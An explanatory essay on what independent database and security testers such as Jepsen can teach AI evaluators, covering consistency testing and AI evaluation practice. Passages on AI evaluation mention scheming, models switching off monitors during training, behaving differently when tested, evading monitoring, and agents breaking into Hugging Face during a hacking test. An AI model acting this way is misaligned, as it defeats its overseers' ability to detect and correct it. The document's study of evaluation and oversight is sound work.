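# What independent software testers can teach AI evaluators

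## Who tests the makers' claims, and why anyone needs to

The company that makes a software product, called the vendor, publishes claims about it, such as that a database never loses data, a security program stops attacks, or an AI model is safe enough to release. A claim here means a statement that a test could show to be false. An independent tester is a person or organisation outside the vendor that runs such tests and reports the results to others. A tester of AI systems is usually called an evaluator.

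Outsiders have tested databases since the 1980s, and several security laboratories have operated for more than twenty years. AI evaluation is much younger, but lawmakers have begun to rely on it. In September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed a law setting standards for organisations that employ AI evaluators and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations.

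### Why buyers cannot check for themselves

A promise never to lose data is hard to check because the failures that break it are rare and often silent. Many large databases are distributed, which means that they run on several computers, called nodes. Several nodes each hold a copy of the same data, called a replica, so that the data survive if one machine breaks. The nodes exchange messages over a network to keep the replicas in agreement. Sometimes the messages between some nodes stop arriving although every machine is still running, which engineers call a network partition. Its causes include faulty switches, configuration mistakes, congestion and diggers that cut through cables. Bailis and Kingsbury surveyed such failures in real systems in *The Network is Reliable*, whose title is a well-known false assumption among programmers.

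A 2013 test of Redis, a widely used database, shows how a partition can cause data loss. InfoQ's *Jepsen*, an early account of the database tests of that name, describes it. The tester ran Redis on five nodes and cut two of them off from the other three. The pair included the primary, the node that accepts new data and copies it to the rest. After a few seconds the software promoted one of the other three nodes to primary as well, so for a while two primaries accepted data independently. When the connection came back, the software demoted the original primary and discarded data that only its side had accepted. The test programs had tried to store 2,000 numbers and had received confirmation for 1,998 of them, but only 872 were in the database at the end.

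A customer who tried out Redis for a month on a healthy network would have seen none of this. Other faults can go unnoticed for reasons unrelated to the network. In 2020 Jepsen found that PostgreSQL, another popular database, could let simultaneous transactions miss each other's effects, even at the setting meant to prevent this. According to Jepsen's *All Posts*, the fault, found in version 12.3, had apparently been there since version 9.1, which introduced the guarantee in its current form. Anyone could have looked for it during those years because PostgreSQL's source code is public, but public access is evidently not enough if nobody has the time and the method to check.

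Security products pose a different difficulty, because customers cannot easily tell whether they work. Malware is software written to do harm, such as a virus or a program that locks files for ransom. Endpoint protection (antivirus is the older name) is software that runs on devices such as laptops and servers and tries to detect and block malware. Early products mostly compared files with lists of known malware, while many newer ones use machine learning to recognise malware that is on no list. After a year without trouble, a customer does not know whether the product worked, nobody attacked, or the product missed an attack that the customer has yet to notice. To find out, the customer would have to collect current malware and run it on machines connected to the internet, which few companies would want to do.

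Even specialists find it hard to test security products. SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry* calls antivirus testing "profoundly difficult", because laboratories that test different products by different methods can easily introduce bias unintentionally. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, the research firm Forrester says that a security product can be something of a black box to buyers.

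With AI models, the buyer's own experience is an even poorer guide. Someone who uses a model to draft letters learns very little about how it would respond to a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack, or what it might do as an agent, working through a long task by itself and operating other software. The people at risk may also not be customers. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Outside evaluation of AI therefore has to serve governments and the general public as well as buyers, which was less often true of databases.

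Even a buyer who knew exactly what to test would usually find the testing too expensive. A single Jepsen analysis often takes months. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it needed other AI models to go through the material. Semafor reports that this used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and that OpenAI covered the bill. Few customers would spend that much to check one product, even though the result would be useful to all the others. An independent tester who publishes the result spreads the cost, but someone still has to pay the tester.

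Finally, the vendor knows more than the buyer. It has the complete design, the complaints from other customers and the results of its own tests, and it wants to make the sale. But vendors are often unaware of their own products' faults. When the software company Orkes worked with Jepsen to evaluate its database ParticleDB, they found 96 issues, most of which Orkes had fixed by the end of the collaboration, according to Jepsen's *Distributed Systems Safety Research*. Outside tests can also show that a product is better than its vendor says. In 2024 Jepsen found that the database Datomic appeared to give stronger guarantees between transactions than its makers claimed. Outside testing is therefore useful even when vendors are honest, because they can mistakenly overstate or understate what their products do.

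Jepsen says in its ethics policy that its tests are experiments, so they can prove that errors exist but never that there are none. A clean report still gives the buyer some reason for confidence, and how much depends on how hard the tester tried to make the product fail.

### The testers

**Databases.** Jepsen is the work of the programmer Kyle Kingsbury and, more recently, several co-authors. Since 2013 it has examined more than two dozen databases and related systems, some of them repeatedly, including five published analyses of MongoDB. It practises adversarial testing, which means trying to make a product fail under faults or attacks that could occur in real use. Jepsen runs the actual software, breaks the network between its nodes and compares the outcome with the documentation. Its reports are free to read and serve engineers who choose or operate databases. Vendors can hire Jepsen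 to examine their products, and it also does unpaid analyses.

**Security products.** Here there are many laboratories, and several grew out of journalism or a hobby.

- Virus Bulletin certifies anti-malware products and tests email filters for companies. Its VB100 certificate, which Virus Bulletin's *VB Testing* dates to 1998, tells buyers that a product meets a basic standard. It does not mean that the product is the best available.
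- AV-TEST has worked from Magdeburg in Germany since 2004. It analyses new malware and compares security products, for vendors that want to improve them as well as for magazines and end users.
- AV-Comparatives, in Innsbruck, goes back to a virus that hit Andreas Clementi's computer in 1993 and made him curious about antivirus software. According to AV-Comparatives' *Celebrating 20 Years of Excellence in Cybersecurity*, he and Peter Stelzhammer began to publish regular results in 2004. The public can read them free of charge.
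- SE Labs, a British company, opened in 2015. Its founder, Simon Edwards, had reported on security for magazines and had run a test laboratory inside a magazine publisher. The company tests endpoint, network and cloud products. In SE Labs' *Employee Spotlight* Edwards describes two kinds of customer: vendors that want to find and fix weaknesses, and large companies that want a second opinion before they spend millions.
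- NSS Labs, in Austin, Texas, tested products that protect networks, data centres and endpoints, and sold reports to companies. It fought several vendors in court and closed abruptly in October 2020. Its reports from 2013 onwards survive in the *Research Library* of CyberRatings.org.

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, runs a somewhat different test. Its staff study a known group of attackers, recreate the group's methods and use them against a mock company network running the vendors' products. Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that vendors volunteer and that MITRE does not rank them. MITRE publishes the results, mainly for the security staff who choose and operate such products.

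Vendors can also decline to take part. Only 11 joined MITRE's 2025 round, down from 19 the year before, and Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks were among those missing, as Forrester noted. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos joined a new testing programme at SE Labs in September 2026, while MITRE's evaluations were facing changes. A security vendor that dislikes one tester can often go to another, which leaves buyers with fewer results to compare.

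METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It measures what agents can do and, more recently, whether they might take actions nobody intended and whether anyone would notice in time. It publishes for the public, governments and companies.

Apollo Research, founded in 2023, focuses on what researchers call scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. According to *About Apollo*, it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and became a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter, in 2026. It provides assessments to AI developers and advises governments.

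Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates AI incidents and builds tools for examining what agents have done. According to its *Governance*, Transluce also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that published a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, in December 2025.

Some governments have their own evaluators. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, some of them before release, and informs the British government about the risks. It is also one of METR's partners and funders, so the AI evaluators are not entirely separate from one another.

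### What is different about AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, copy it or train it further. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. The model that customers get comes from a late checkpoint, and there are often many earlier ones that nobody outside the company has used.

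Most leading developers don't release the weights of their best models. Customers use these models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Evaluators read it for signs of why a model did what it did, but customers may get only a summary of it, or nothing.

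Software testers have usually been in a stronger position than AI evaluators because they can obtain the same product as customers, which is enough to check what the vendor has promised those customers. Jepsen can install a finished database on its own machines and repeatedly cut the connections between them, without the source code or the vendor's help. A security laboratory can buy a licence. However, some licences contain a DeWitt clause, which forbids users to publish test results without the vendor's consent. Some databases run only on the vendor's computers, though Jepsen still tested Amazon's hosted version of PostgreSQL in 2025 and reported a flaw. Some AI developers, meanwhile, publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run those models freely.

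Buying a product and testing it is not enough to check many claims about AI, because they concern models that are not yet on sale. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that when Apollo assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it compared the model with pre-release checkpoints, which no evaluator could have bought. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Our blog* argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It proposed using embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access to internal models, data or staff. Apollo does this sort of work and stands to gain from more of it, but its point about timing is hard to dispute, because agents that do damage during development do so before there is a product to buy.

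Other claims concern the developer's own conduct rather than a product. A company may state that it watches its internal agents closely enough to stop a dangerous one, or that it would hold back a model that failed its safety tests. To check the first claim, an evaluator would have to see the monitoring system at work and probably try to evade it. The second depends on what managers do under commercial pressure, and it may be impossible to test in advance. Jepsen rarely faces such questions, because a test that catches a database losing confirmed data has exposed a failure whatever the vendor's staff intended.

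All these testers face much the same tasks. A tester has to turn the vendor's claim into a test that can fail, then publish the test so that others can repeat it. The tester should test the same product that customers get, and needs a way to obtain it, with or without the vendor's permission. The work also needs funding that doesn't influence the result. Before publication, tester and vendor may have to agree on what the report can reveal and when, and a vendor that dislikes the findings may fight back, as NSS Labs discovered. When testers settle all this separately, buyers can be left with results that nobody can compare, so some testers have agreed on common rules with one another and with vendors.

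## Turning a vendor's claim into a test that can fail

Database vendors often describe what they promise in one or two technical words, such as "serializable" transactions. Computer scientists have defined many of these words exactly, so a tester can identify the results a promise rules out and try to make the database produce one. Claims about AI models rarely come with such definitions, so evaluators have to decide for themselves much of what the claims mean.

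### How a Jepsen analysis works

Jepsen first reads the database's documentation to find what the vendor promises. In its ethics policy, Jepsen commits to supporting its interpretation with excerpts. It then restates the promise as a consistency model, a rule that defines which results a database may produce.

Serializability is one such model. A transaction is a group of operations that the database treats as a unit, such as taking money out of one account and putting it into another. Databases usually run many transactions at once. A database is serializable if the results always look as though it had run them one at a time, in some order. A stricter model, strong serializability, also requires that if one transaction finished before another started, it comes first in that order.

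Next, Jepsen installs the software on a cluster of nodes. A program generates random operations, and several clients send them to the database at the same time. Random operations often produce odd combinations that people writing test cases by hand tend to miss. Meanwhile, another part of the test program causes faults. It might cut network connections, set the nodes' clocks to different times, or kill the database on one node while the others keep running.

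The test program keeps a history, which records when each request began, when it ended and what the database returned. Some requests succeed, some fail, and some have an unknown outcome because the connection broke before the response arrived. The database may or may not have carried out the unknown ones, so the test has to allow for both. If it counted them as failures, it would wrongly report that some databases had returned data that was never written.

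Finally, a checking program compares the history with the model. A single history that is inconsistent with the model refutes the promise, even if millions of operations succeeded.

### A history with no possible order

Suppose two transactions, T1 and T2, each read a list and then add a number to the end of it. A third transaction, T3, reads the list later.

| Transaction | List it read | Number it appended | Database's answer |
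|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | [ ] | 1 | confirmed |
| T2 | [ ] | 2 | confirmed |
| T3 | [1, 2] | none | confirmed |

Both numbers are in the list, but no ordering of the transactions could have produced these results, so the database is not serializable. If T1 ran before T2, then T2 should have found the 1 in the list, but it found nothing. If T2 ran before T1, then T1 should have found the 2, and the final list would be [2, 1]. Moving T3 doesn't fix either case.

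The same argument works with dependencies, which are easier for a computer to handle. The 1 comes before the 2 in the final list, so T1 must precede T2. But T2 read the list without the 1, so T2 must also precede T1. If we draw an arrow from each transaction to the one that must follow it, the arrows form a loop, or cycle. A set of transactions has a serial order only if its arrows contain no cycle.

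Neither number was lost in this example, but the same pattern can destroy data through what engineers call a lost update. Suppose T1 and T2 each read a bank balance of $100. T1 adds a $10 deposit and writes $110, then T2 adds a $20 deposit and writes $120. The balance should be $130, but T2 has overwritten the first deposit.

Whether the vendor has broken its promise depends on which isolation level it promised. Databases offer several of these levels, which differ in how well they keep simultaneous transactions from interfering with one another. Read Committed, a popular weaker level, mainly prevents transactions from seeing one another's unfinished work. It permits the history above, so a vendor that promised only Read Committed would have kept its promise.

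### How Elle finds the cycles

Three transactions are easy to check by hand, but ten can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a real test involves far more than ten. Jepsen therefore uses a checker called Elle, which Kingsbury and Alvaro (2020) presented as a way to detect isolation failures from the outside. Elle builds a graph instead of trying every order. Each transaction is a point, and Elle draws an arrow wherever the history shows that one transaction must precede another.

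Elle draws an arrow between two transactions for three main reasons. One transaction may have written something that another then built on, as when T2's number came after T1's. One may have read what another wrote, as T3 read the numbers from T1 and T2. Or one may have read the data as they were before another changed them, as T2 did when it read an empty list. Elle then looks for groups of transactions in which the arrows lead from every member to every other. Computers can find such groups quickly, even in a large graph. Each group contains at least one cycle, and Elle shows the user a short one.

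The transactions add each number to a list only once, so that anyone who reads the list sees all earlier additions in order. If the transactions overwrote a single value instead, a reader would see only the latest one and would have to guess what came before it. Elle can still draw some conclusions from such data, but fewer.

Elle also classifies cycles by the kinds of arrows they contain. The cycle between T1 and T2 has exactly one arrow that comes from reading old data, so it belongs to the class G-single. Each class is incompatible with certain isolation levels, so the user learns which promises the database broke. Older checkers that use general-purpose solvers may only report that no valid order exists. Elle identifies the few transactions responsible and shows why they conflict, so the vendor's engineers can check the reasoning themselves.

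Kingsbury and Alvaro report that Elle found anomalies in every database they checked. They also say it misses certain anomalies in transactions that search for data by a condition, and cannot yet identify exactly which isolation levels a history satisfies.

Other people can run these tests too. *Run Jepsen against CloudNativePG to see sync replication prevent data loss* (2025) describes an engineer's lab exercise with CloudNativePG, a system for running PostgreSQL on a cluster. After the test killed the primary node, a read at 40.66 seconds showed that the database had lost every update made between 24.57 and 27.42 seconds. The engineer then turned on synchronous replication, which makes the primary wait for a replica to receive new data before confirming the write. This prevents the loss but makes outages slightly longer. Elle still reported a few cycles in that run, because a database can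 keep all confirmed data and still fail to isolate transactions.

### Tests of NATS, MariaDB and TigerBeetle

NATS passes messages between programs, and its JetStream component stores them. Jepsen published an analysis of version 2.12.1 in December 2025. Much of it concerned when data reach the disk. When a program saves something, the operating system usually keeps it in memory for a while, and anything still in memory is lost if the power fails. A program can make the operating system write the data to disk at once, which is called flushing, but this is slow. By default, NATS flushed only every two minutes and confirmed messages without waiting for a flush.

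If one machine fails, the replicas on other machines normally have the messages. Jepsen found that NATS could lose confirmed messages when several machines lost power together. An operating system crash on just one machine could also cause losses if it coincided with network delays or paused processes. NATS also lost messages when Jepsen damaged the data files on a minority of the nodes.

The vendor, Synadia, defended the two-minute interval as a compromise, arguing that operators can change it to choose between speed and durability. This is a fair point about design, and some customers surely prefer the speed. But an operator who didn't know about the setting could easily assume that a confirmed message was safe on disk. Synadia and Jepsen could disagree about the right default and still agree on what happens when the power fails.

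The vendor of MariaDB Galera Cluster, a distributed database, claimed an isolation level "between Serializable and Repeatable Read", as quoted in Jepsen's *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* (2026). This claim names a range instead of a single level, but even Repeatable Read, the weaker end, forbids lost updates. Jepsen tested versions 12.1.2 to 12.2.2 and found lost updates on a healthy cluster, so the claim was false for every level in that range.

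Jepsen also found two ways in which the cluster lost confirmed transactions. With the recommended settings, it confirmed transactions before flushing them to disk, so they could disappear if nodes crashed in quick succession. It occasionally lost transactions when process crashes and network partitions occurred together. Clients also regularly read out-of-date data.

TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, is an example of a good result. Its vendor promised strong serializability and paid for the analysis. Jepsen's *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* reports only two safety problems. Queries with several conditions could return incomplete results, and a debugging function gave wrong timestamps. The database withstood disk corruption exceptionally well, even when Jepsen damaged the files of every replica, though it had no way to recover a node that had lost all its data. By version 0.16.45,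 the vendor had dealt with everything except one design choice, which made clients retry failed requests forever.

Jepsen concluded that from version 0.16.30 TigerBeetle "appeared to meet" its promise. The wording is cautious because no test can prove the absence of errors, and Jepsen gives several reasons why a test might miss one. The test program has its own bugs, which can hide errors or raise false alarms, so staff check anomalies by hand. Memory and computing time limit how long a history they can check. Because the tests run on a real database in real time, they can try far fewer sequences of events than a model checker, a program that works systematically through the possible states of an abstract design. But a model checker would miss mistakes that programmers made when turning the design into software, which Jepsen often finds.

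### Apollo's proposal for AI

Apollo Research wants to evaluate AI developers in a similar way. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) proposes that outside evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo describes the principles as a minimal starting point and says many follow established practice for independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

A day later came a list of claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) starts by narrowing the subject. People use the word "scheming" for a variety of behaviours, so Apollo asks a smaller question: do models ever try to subvert the methods by which developers align and control them or their successors? It then argues that a developer can safely continue only if it can confidently make four claims:

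- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke the model suggest that it has no tendency towards subversion.
- The model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Some of these claims are easier to refute than others. The one about internal use is the most like a database vendor's promise, because a single attempt would disprove it. But the evaluator needs complete records of what the model did and the ability to recognise an attempt in them. The claim about training could also fail on one example, such as a training task in which the model earned a higher score by switching off a monitor. To find one, the evaluator would need access to the tasks and scores, which no customer has.

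To test the claim that the developer would detect subversive reasoning, an evaluator could plant examples of such reasoning in the records and count how many the monitoring system catches. Catching all of 100 planted examples would not show that the system catches everything, because a system that misses 3% of such cases would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. Planted examples may also be easier to spot than real ones. Still, the developer and the evaluator could agree on a pass mark before the experiment.

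The remaining claim, about strong evaluations, is the hardest to test. Two evaluators could look at the same results and reasonably disagree about whether the evaluations were strong enough and whether the findings still "suggest" that the model is harmless.

Apollo Research has begun to try the approach. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four areas that correspond to the four claims. Claim-based evaluation of this kind is mostly a plan until they report, though METR has already checked a developer's published claims against internal evidence.

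### What METR made of Anthropic's Risk Report

In August 2026, Anthropic published its second report on the risks from its Claude models. Parts of this *Risk Report* (2026) already have the form that Apollo recommends. The chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, consists largely of eight numbered claims with arguments for each. One claim is that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and another is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could occur.

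METR reviewed a different chapter, about automated research and development (R&D). The worry here is that AI could speed up the development of more capable AI until safety work can't keep up. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

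METR did its own calculation with the private figures, and one of the company's leading indicators gave a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess and was not false, but most readers would assume that the speed-up was safely below two, when the company could not tell whether it was above or below.

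In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These conclusions are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But the second matters in practice, because a company that has crossed such a threshold has to act differently.

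In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating R&D in any field. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that this argument relied on a staff survey too weak to support it. The survey had few respondents and coarse questions, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research long before it could do all of it.

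METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR was mainly testing an argument, which Jepsen seldom has to do, because a database vendor's reasons for believing that its product is serializable don't affect whether a test finds a cycle.

### What the AI evaluators lack

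AI evaluators most obviously lack a formal specification. Jepsen can take the definition of serializability from decades of database theory, and the vendor will usually accept it. No comparable definition exists for "low risk" or even for "subversion", although Apollo's narrower definition is a step towards one. Claims about AI also tend to be probabilistic. One loss of confirmed data disproves the claim that a database never loses any, but one counterexample, or perhaps even several, wouldn't disprove the claim that something is "unlikely".

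The dispute over Anthropic's research speed shows how hard it is to agree on a failure condition, even one that includes a number. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes what the company will do as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall capabilities improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI was contributing much to the research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research is the cause, rather than, say, more computing power.

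Nearly every part of this definition needs interpretation, including how to measure overall capabilities, how long a period has to be to count as sustained, and when AI began to contribute much. The press also described the public claim using a different comparison. In Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the question was whether research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, rather than whether models are improving twice as fast as they used to. Researchers might run experiments at double speed and still spend much of their time waiting for computers.

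By November 2026, people applying the definition had reached different verdicts. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, concluded from the policy and METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Brinsa notes that METR's separate assessment of research speed, much of whose evidence Anthropic redacted, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on assumptions about the difficulty of test tasks. Nobody disputes a Jepsen result in this way, because the history either contains a cycle or does not.

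Evaluators also need to know whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. They call this drawing out elicitation. A model may fail a task because it lacked good instructions, the right tools or enough time, and then succeed when the task is set up better. It may also behave differently if it detects that it is probably being tested. A failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, although a success proves that it has one. This is a problem because reassuring claims about a model are usually that it cannot do something.

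*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) made this point about AI evaluations in general. It argued that evaluations depend on assumptions, including that the evaluators have thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Many of these assumptions could not be well justified at the time. Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make developers state their assumptions openly and defend them, which would at least give an outside evaluator something specific to challenge.

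Elicitation has become harder as models have improved. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR had too few hard tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement rested partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

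Anthropic had the same difficulty. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, observes that the company kept its "low" rating for automated research with less confidence than before, because models now do so well on its best task-based tests that the scores reveal little. A tester who runs out of hard tasks is in roughly the position of a Jepsen engineer with no faults left to inject. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

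### Signs that a claim is too vague to test

An evaluator can often spot an untestable claim before spending any money on it. There are several warning signs:

- Nobody has stated what would count against the claim. "Threat modeling is sufficient", from Anthropic's list, is of this kind unless the company explains what an insufficient effort would look like.
- The claim contains words of degree without a number. Several of Anthropic's claims use "somewhat unlikely", which one reader could take to mean 40% and another 10%.
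- There is a number but no fixed comparison, as with research that is "twice as fast".
- The claim leaves out the conditions. A promise that a system keeps every confirmed message means little until the vendor says whether it holds with the default settings and during a power cut.
- The main support for the claim is that nobody has found a problem, and there is no account of how hard anyone looked. METR itself relied partly on such evidence in its earlier review, when it cited the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

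Vendors and evaluators can make many of these claims testable by rewriting them before the test. A developer claiming that its research is not yet twice as fast could specify a set of benchmarks and two periods to compare, and decide in advance how to treat a result whose margin of error includes a twofold speedup. But the rewritten claim would be narrower. A developer could honestly satisfy it while its research sped up in ways the benchmarks did not measure, and the public would still want to know about that.

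## Publishing tests that others can repeat

A vendor that dislikes a test result can always say that the tester made a mistake. Courts and regulators can settle such arguments by demanding the company's records, but most independent testers have no legal powers. Kyle Kingsbury had none when he began testing databases in 2013, but he could publish the code for each test with its result, so that anyone who doubted him, including the vendor's engineers, could run it.

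### How Jepsen came to be believed

Kingsbury's first posts, in May 2013, covered PostgreSQL, Redis, MongoDB and Riak. He worked on them in his spare time. The code was in a public repository, with instructions for setting up a similar five-node cluster at home.

MongoDB let users choose how many nodes had to receive new data before the database confirmed it. Even with the strictest choice, a majority of nodes, the database lost two of about 5,700 confirmed writes in Kingsbury's test. MongoDB's engineers agreed that this looked like a bug in which the server reported success when a connection failed, though they could easily have blamed such a small loss on the tester. Kingsbury's blog page *Everything Tagged "Jepsen"* records that MongoDB fixed the bug a few releases later.

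Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and blogs as antirez, praised Kingsbury for having "attacked" the databases. He wanted outsiders to look for weaknesses in databases so that vendors could fix them, as happens in computer security. In 2020, Redis Labs paid for an analysis of Redis-Raft, a new system intended to give Redis much stronger guarantees. *Redis-Raft 1b3fbf6* (Kingsbury, 2020) reported 21 issues in the development builds, including one that lost all data whenever a new primary took over. The developers appeared to have fixed all but one of the issues.

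Aerospike advertised its product as an ACID database, one that provides atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability, the traditional properties of reliable transactions. In 2015 Kingsbury showed that it lost updates during network partitions, and a user on the company's forum asked for a technical response, "not a marketing one". Aerospike apologised for "overstepping the bounds with our marketing pitch". It said it had chosen to keep the database available rather than consistent during partitions, and admitted that its documentation had explained this poorly.

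Two years later, Aerospike asked and paid for a second analysis. *Aerospike 3.99.0.3* (Kingsbury, 2018) reports that the first one had led the company to put off new features and redesign core components. The company had also built a new mode with stronger guarantees. After one more fix, this mode passed hundreds of tests with network partitions, though it could still lose data if the nodes' clocks differed by more than 27 seconds or a process paused for longer than that. But until January 2018, the company still claimed in its documentation that Aerospike kept data consistent partly by "eliminating partition formation", although no database can stop a network from dropping messages.

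Published tests can also settle technical disagreements. In 2015 Vadim Tkachenko, the chief technology officer of the database company Percona, objected to Kingsbury's results for Galera, a clustering system that Percona's product relied on. Kingsbury adapted his tests to that product and confirmed that the locking method Tkachenko recommended prevented the errors. He also showed that Tkachenko had misunderstood which settings the original test used.

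By January 2016 vendors were paying for analyses. RethinkDB, one of the first, did well in the usual tests, so Kingsbury offered its developers a harder one that added and removed nodes while it ran. That test exposed a fault that could lose data and make tables unavailable, and RethinkDB released fixes.

When a vendor fixes a reported fault, that is strong evidence that the tester was right, because few companies would change their product to correct a fault they didn't believe in. But if a tester finds no faults, there is no fix to confirm the result.

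Jepsen has had to correct clean results. In 2015 Kingsbury concluded that MongoDB's writes were safe at the majority setting, but Kingsbury (2017) wrote in *MongoDB 3.4.0-rc3* that this was "not entirely correct", because new tests had found ways to lose data written at that setting. Testing software can be faulty too. In October 2026 Jepsen fixed what it called a major safety bug in one part of Elle, its checking program. Jepsen promises to supply complete code with every analysis and to correct its mistakes publicly. A tester who does both gives critics a way to find errors and some reason to report them.

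### The dispute over MongoDB 4.2.6

By 2018 MongoDB was a regular customer of Jepsen and ran Jepsen tests as part of its own development. That year it paid for an analysis of version 3.6.4. The results depended heavily on two settings, read concern and write concern, which control how widely the database must copy data before it shows the data to a reader or confirms a write. Jepsen's *MongoDB 3.6.4* found that a new feature for keeping related operations in order worked if users set both to the majority level, but not with the default settings.

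MongoDB published a web page about its work with Jepsen. Kingsbury (2020), in *MongoDB 4.2.6*, complained that the page covered only the passing results, didn't mention the settings and put the link to the report in a footnote. On the same page, MongoDB claimed to offer "among the strongest data consistency, correctness, and safety guarantees" of any database, and it advertised "full ACID transactions" on its home page. In a more technical paper, MongoDB promised only snapshot isolation, which means each transaction sees the database as it was at a single moment, but simultaneous transactions can sometimes miss each other's changes.

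Kingsbury tested the transactions in May 2020, this time without payment. He installed MongoDB's official software on nine nodes. Two groups of three nodes each held part of the data, and the other three kept track of the cluster. Each transaction had one to four steps, and each step read a list or added a number to one. In some runs he cut the primary nodes off from the rest.

Some of the trouble came from MongoDB's design. Transactions used weaker defaults even if a customer had chosen safe settings for the whole database. In one 30-second test with network partitions, MongoDB confirmed and then lost updates to eight documents. One list grew to seven numbers and then became empty. Customers could avoid this by choosing safe settings for each transaction, and MongoDB's documentation explained how. But MongoDB's own research suggested that about 80% of the users of its hosted service kept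 the default write setting and 99.6% kept the default read setting, so many of them had probably never read the relevant page.

Other errors appeared even at the strongest settings. During network partitions, MongoDB sometimes applied the same transaction twice, so a number the test had added once appeared twice in the list. Pairs of transactions read each other's changes, which is impossible if either ran first. One transaction read a list that already contained the number it was about to add. Snapshot isolation forbids all of these errors, so MongoDB failed to provide even the narrower guarantee it had claimed.

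Kingsbury suspected that the database was wrongly retrying transactions after errors. He tried to turn retries off, but transactions ignored that setting too. On 26 May, eleven days after the report's date, MongoDB said it had found a bug in the retry mechanism that it believed was responsible.

MongoDB described the bug in a public notice. When a customer's program sent a request to complete a transaction and got no clear response, it would send the request again. If a new primary had taken over in the meantime, the part of MongoDB that directs requests could wrongly report that the transaction had failed and should be restarted. The program would then run the transaction a second time, although the first attempt had succeeded. The bug affected transactions that wrote to one group of nodes and read from at least one other. MongoDB fixed it in version 4.2.8.

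The argument over the word "ACID" was less clear-cut. In a test without faults, 1,461 of 13,914 transactions belonged to cycles, so the results were not serializable. Snapshot isolation allows such cycles, so these were not bugs. Kingsbury complained that a customer who read "full ACID transactions" might well expect full isolation. He recommended "snapshot isolated" instead, which at least has an exact definition.

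MongoDB later rewrote its page about Jepsen. The page now describes the bug and the fix, and says that the company has added a check for the fault to its own tests. It also mentions the settings that the 2018 results required, and no longer includes the claim about "the strongest" guarantees. From version 5.0, MongoDB waits by default for a majority of nodes to acknowledge a write before confirming it. This change probably matters most, because so few customers ever changed the settings.

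### When vendors run the tests themselves

Many vendors now run Jepsen's software themselves, which is mostly good for customers. In its own Jepsen-style testing, MongoDB found that nodes that should have held identical data did not. *Investigate replica set data mismatch from Jepsen testing* records a fix in version 4.4.0. But a vendor that runs the tests also chooses which ones to run and how to describe the results.

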